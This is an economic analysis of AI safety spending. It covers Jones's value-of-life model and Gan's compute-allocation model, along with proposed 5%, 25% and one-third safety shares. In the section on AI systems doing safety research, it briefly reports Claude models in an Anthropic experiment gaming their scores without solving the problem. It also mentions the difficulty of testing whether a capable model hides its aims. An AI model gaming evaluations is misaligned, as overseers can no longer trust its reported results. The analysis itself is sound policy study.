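Jones starts from the value that American agencies use to judge safety rules, about $10 million for each life saved. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, this amount justifies spending at least 5 percent of GDP a year, even if we give no weight to future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

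This reasoning assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In Jones's baseline case, it can remove at most half, with diminishing returns:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending nothing leaves the risk at 1 percent, and spending a full year's GDP (about $30 trillion) lowers it to 0.75 percent.

From these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He then ran the model ten million times with different values for the size of the risk, the effect of spending, the value of life and the time available. In 65 percent of the runs, the best choice was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year. In 33 percent, it was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

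The baseline result is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and, according to the formula, lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000. The likely explanation is that Jones's equation counts only one year of lost consumption although the spending lasts ten. If the cost includes all ten years, even the first dollars each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing. The 65 percent figure would presumably fall a lot too. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the equation and the figure.

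The case for large spending is stronger if the danger is greater or the research works better. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk were 5 percent and everything else stayed the same, each of the first dollars spent would buy about $2 worth of safety.

A break-even calculation avoids assuming how well the research works. Suppose twelve developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. If one-third of it went to safety, they would spend $40 billion a year, or $400 billion over ten years. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it saves 40,000 American lives on average, which means lowering the risk of catastrophe by about 0.012 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the research has to remove just over a hundredth of it. At a 5 percent share, the developers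 would spend $60 billion over the ten years, and the research would have to remove about a five-hundredth of that risk.

That seems a low threshold, though nobody has measured whether safety research meets it. The calculation also can't show which share is best. One-third of all twelve budgets combined is less than 0.15 percent of GDP, so a country that accepted Jones's 1 percent would consider every proposed share too small. Jones's figure also covers more than research, since his slides mention slowing AI down and focusing on narrow systems as possible ways to reduce the risk.

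*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's results to argue that the United States should spend thousands of times more on AI safety than the roughly $100 million the world spent in 2024. A commenter objects that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, so the same money would save far more people there. The author replies that Jones follows the standard that American agencies apply to Americans. That is a fair answer for a regulator, who does not compare a safety rule with foreign aid, but it is weaker for a philanthropist, who could pay for either.

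### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

In Jones's model, the whole country pays by consuming less. At a company with a fixed stock of chips, either customers get less service or capability research slows down. Gan models a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At this starting split, AI takes 18 months to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The speed of progress depends on this formula:

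pace = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Better models do research faster, so productivity rises as the models improve. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of the research share, so halving the share cuts the pace to about 71 percent (1 ÷ √2) of what it was. Because total compute doubles every six months, a slower developer has more chips when it reaches the later stages. Halving the share therefore delays the finish by about four months, compared with seven and a half months if total compute stayed constant.

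Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of capability research by about three days. It reduces the danger about 25 percent more than taking the same compute from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

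The wait for chips affects customers little if the chips are unsuitable for serving them, as machines built for training might be. Gan compares how much each source of compute reduces cumulative risk per unit of service that customers lose.

| Share of compute that can serve customers after the finish | Risk reduction if customers give up compute | Risk reduction if capability research gives it up |
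|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research, and the two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the finish. Customers should give up the compute if their share is above that threshold, and capability research should contribute too if it is below.

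The threshold depends on Gan's assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking safety compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers can use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent. If the value of additional service to customers diminishes much faster than Gan assumes, capability research should contribute in every case.

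A company left to choose might take the compute from customers rather than from capability research. Anthropic keeps most of its compute for other uses even though customers want more than it supplies, and Gan infers that it values research compute more than the revenue that compute could earn. Under a simple safety floor, such a company would have reason to raise prices or tighten usage limits before it cut capability research. The AI Futures Project's rule that customers must receive 70 percent of compute would prevent this, so the compute would have to come from capability research.

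Gan's model measures lost services rather than money, so it can't show how investors and customers would split the cost. For example, if a developer with $25 billion in revenue had to spend another $2 billion on safety without cutting other research, it could raise its prices by 8 percent, assuming it kept its customers, or let its investors absorb the cost.

### Spending early

In Gan's main example, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table compares two ways of using the freed compute, neither of which slows capability research. Gan tests each with a 75 percent and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at the starting split.

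| Safety share of all compute | Risk, if it starts at 75% | Risk, if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway | 51% | 14% |

Early spending works better because knowledge gained in the first month offers protection for the next seventeen months. Customers also lose less at the beginning, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

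These percentages all depend on the scenario's inputs and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. To set the productivity of safety research, Gan adapts another figure from that example and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent. The drop from 75 to 51 percent therefore follows largely from an assumption that safety research is productive. If the research were a quarter as productive and the underlying danger were the same, the risk would start at 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 97 percent.

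Gan's advice to spend early seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 percent and raise the share to 25 percent later. Both could be right if the 5 percent trial and the increase happen before AI fully automates coding, since Gan's 18 months begin only then. If AI fully automates coding as early as 2027, there is little time for a slow increase.

A constant share is easier to write into law than one that falls as AI advances. Gan tests what a government would lose by fixing the share before it knows how well safety research works. The test uses 13 versions of the model, which vary assumptions such as how productive safety research is and whether it loses some of its value as AI improves. In the ten versions without spillover, the fixed share brings risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest level that any constant share could achieve under the same limit on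 lost services. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

The gap is larger because safety research that also advances capabilities brings the finish date forward, so customers lose less. A government that knew this in advance could require more safety research without increasing customers' losses. In Gan's model, greater spillover should therefore raise the required share. A government that mainly wanted to slow capability research might reasonably lower the share instead.

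### People, projects and diminishing returns

Both models assume that more money or compute produces more safety knowledge. Gan allows for steep diminishing returns, assuming that half of what a developer learns about safety comes from sources that need no reserved compute, such as watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

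Even this may be too optimistic if there are not enough people to do the research. The blog *Astral Codex Ten* estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. A developer that raised its safety spending from $500 million to $2.5 billion would be adding a hundred times their combined budgets. If half of the new money went to researchers who cost $1 million a year each, the company would need 1,000 researchers, and twelve such companies would need 12,000. Nobody appears to have reliably counted how many people could do this work well.

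Companies could move their own capability researchers into safety, which would be much faster than training students. Many of the skills are the same, and the move would also slow capability research. But researchers moved to meet a quota would still need good questions to work on, and experienced safety researchers would have to supervise them instead of doing their own research.

A minimum share of compute can outgrow the field even faster. If compute doubles every six months, a constant share provides eight times as much after 18 months, and no field can train researchers at that rate. Anthropic has also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some projects do need a lot of compute, such as the large scientific experiments and the use of AI to monitor other AI systems that the AI Futures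 Project mentions. A strict definition of qualifying research would exclude most of the monitoring.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems could relieve the shortage of people. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家 reports that the share was below 1 percent in February 2026, and that "leading" a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not think the speed had doubled (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*).

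In an Anthropic experiment, Claude models far outperformed two human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. People might one day have to train AI more capable than themselves in a similar way. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a Claude model worked. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 90 million hours, or about as many as 45,000 people work in a year.

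That comparison greatly overstates what the money would achieve. The experiment used small models, and The Decoder reports that the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The AI researchers also found unexpected ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical for problems whose results a computer can score. The main difficulty in alignment research is therefore shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce deception and other failures that public benchmarks measure, but the company still calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging".

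In 2026, extra money can probably buy much more research on problems where results can be scored reliably than it could a year earlier. It helps less with problems that nobody knows how to test, such as whether a model more capable than its supervisors is hiding its aims. These include much of the long-run research that companies have the least reason to fund. Progress on them still depends on people who can design a convincing test and recognize when an AI doing the research has cheated on it.

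This could change quickly. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully automates AI research and only compute limits the pace. The division of compute would then largely determine how fast safety research advanced relative to capability research, which is a strong argument for a high minimum share for safety. But this is also the scenario in which Anthropic is least certain that anyone could solve alignment, so the compute might still not produce the methods developers need.

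### Comparing 5 percent, 25 percent and one-third

The AI Futures Project's 5 and 25 percent are shares of all compute, while the one-third is a share of research budgets. In Gan's starting split, safety and capability research together use 55 percent of compute. One-third of that 55 percent is about 18 percent of all compute, less than the project's 25 percent.

The next table applies all three figures to the same $10 billion research budget, of which $500 million now goes to safety. The calculations assume that the total stays fixed and that money has the same effect as compute does in Gan's formulas.

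| Required share | Added safety spending | Speed of safety learning | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 25% | $2 billion | 62% faster | 11% slower |
| One-third | $2.83 billion | 79% faster | 16% slower |

The gains in the third column depend on Gan's assumption that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated resources. Gan also considers a case where nine-tenths needs none. A 25 percent share would then speed up learning by only 12 percent, and a one-third share by 16 percent.

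A 5 percent floor may require little of the more careful developers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. The estimate covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. If the floor applied to research compute, Anthropic would already meet it. If it applied to all compute, and research took up 73 percent of the total, Anthropic's share would be 4.4 percent, slightly below the floor. A 5 percent floor could still stop developers from cutting their safety work under pressure and make those that do less catch up. It would also require all of them to keep proper records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to have independent evaluators monitor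 such figures.

At 25 percent, Anthropic would have to quadruple the safety share of its research compute. That is hard to justify given the number of researchers available today, but it becomes more reasonable as AI systems do more of the research and people develop tests to check it. Going from 25 percent to one-third would add $830 million of safety spending. Each added dollar would buy about two-thirds as much learning as a dollar spent to reach 25 percent, assuming the company had enough good projects left. The evidence on people and projects gives no particular reason to choose one-third. A government that also wanted to slow capability research would have a better reason to choose it, but a cap on that research would be more direct.

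A legislature could schedule increases in the required share, for example from 5 to 25 percent over three years. It could let the regulator suspend an increase if safety teams had more money or compute than they could use well. Requiring proof of good results before every increase would be more cautious, but it would delay the early research that does the most good in Gan's model.
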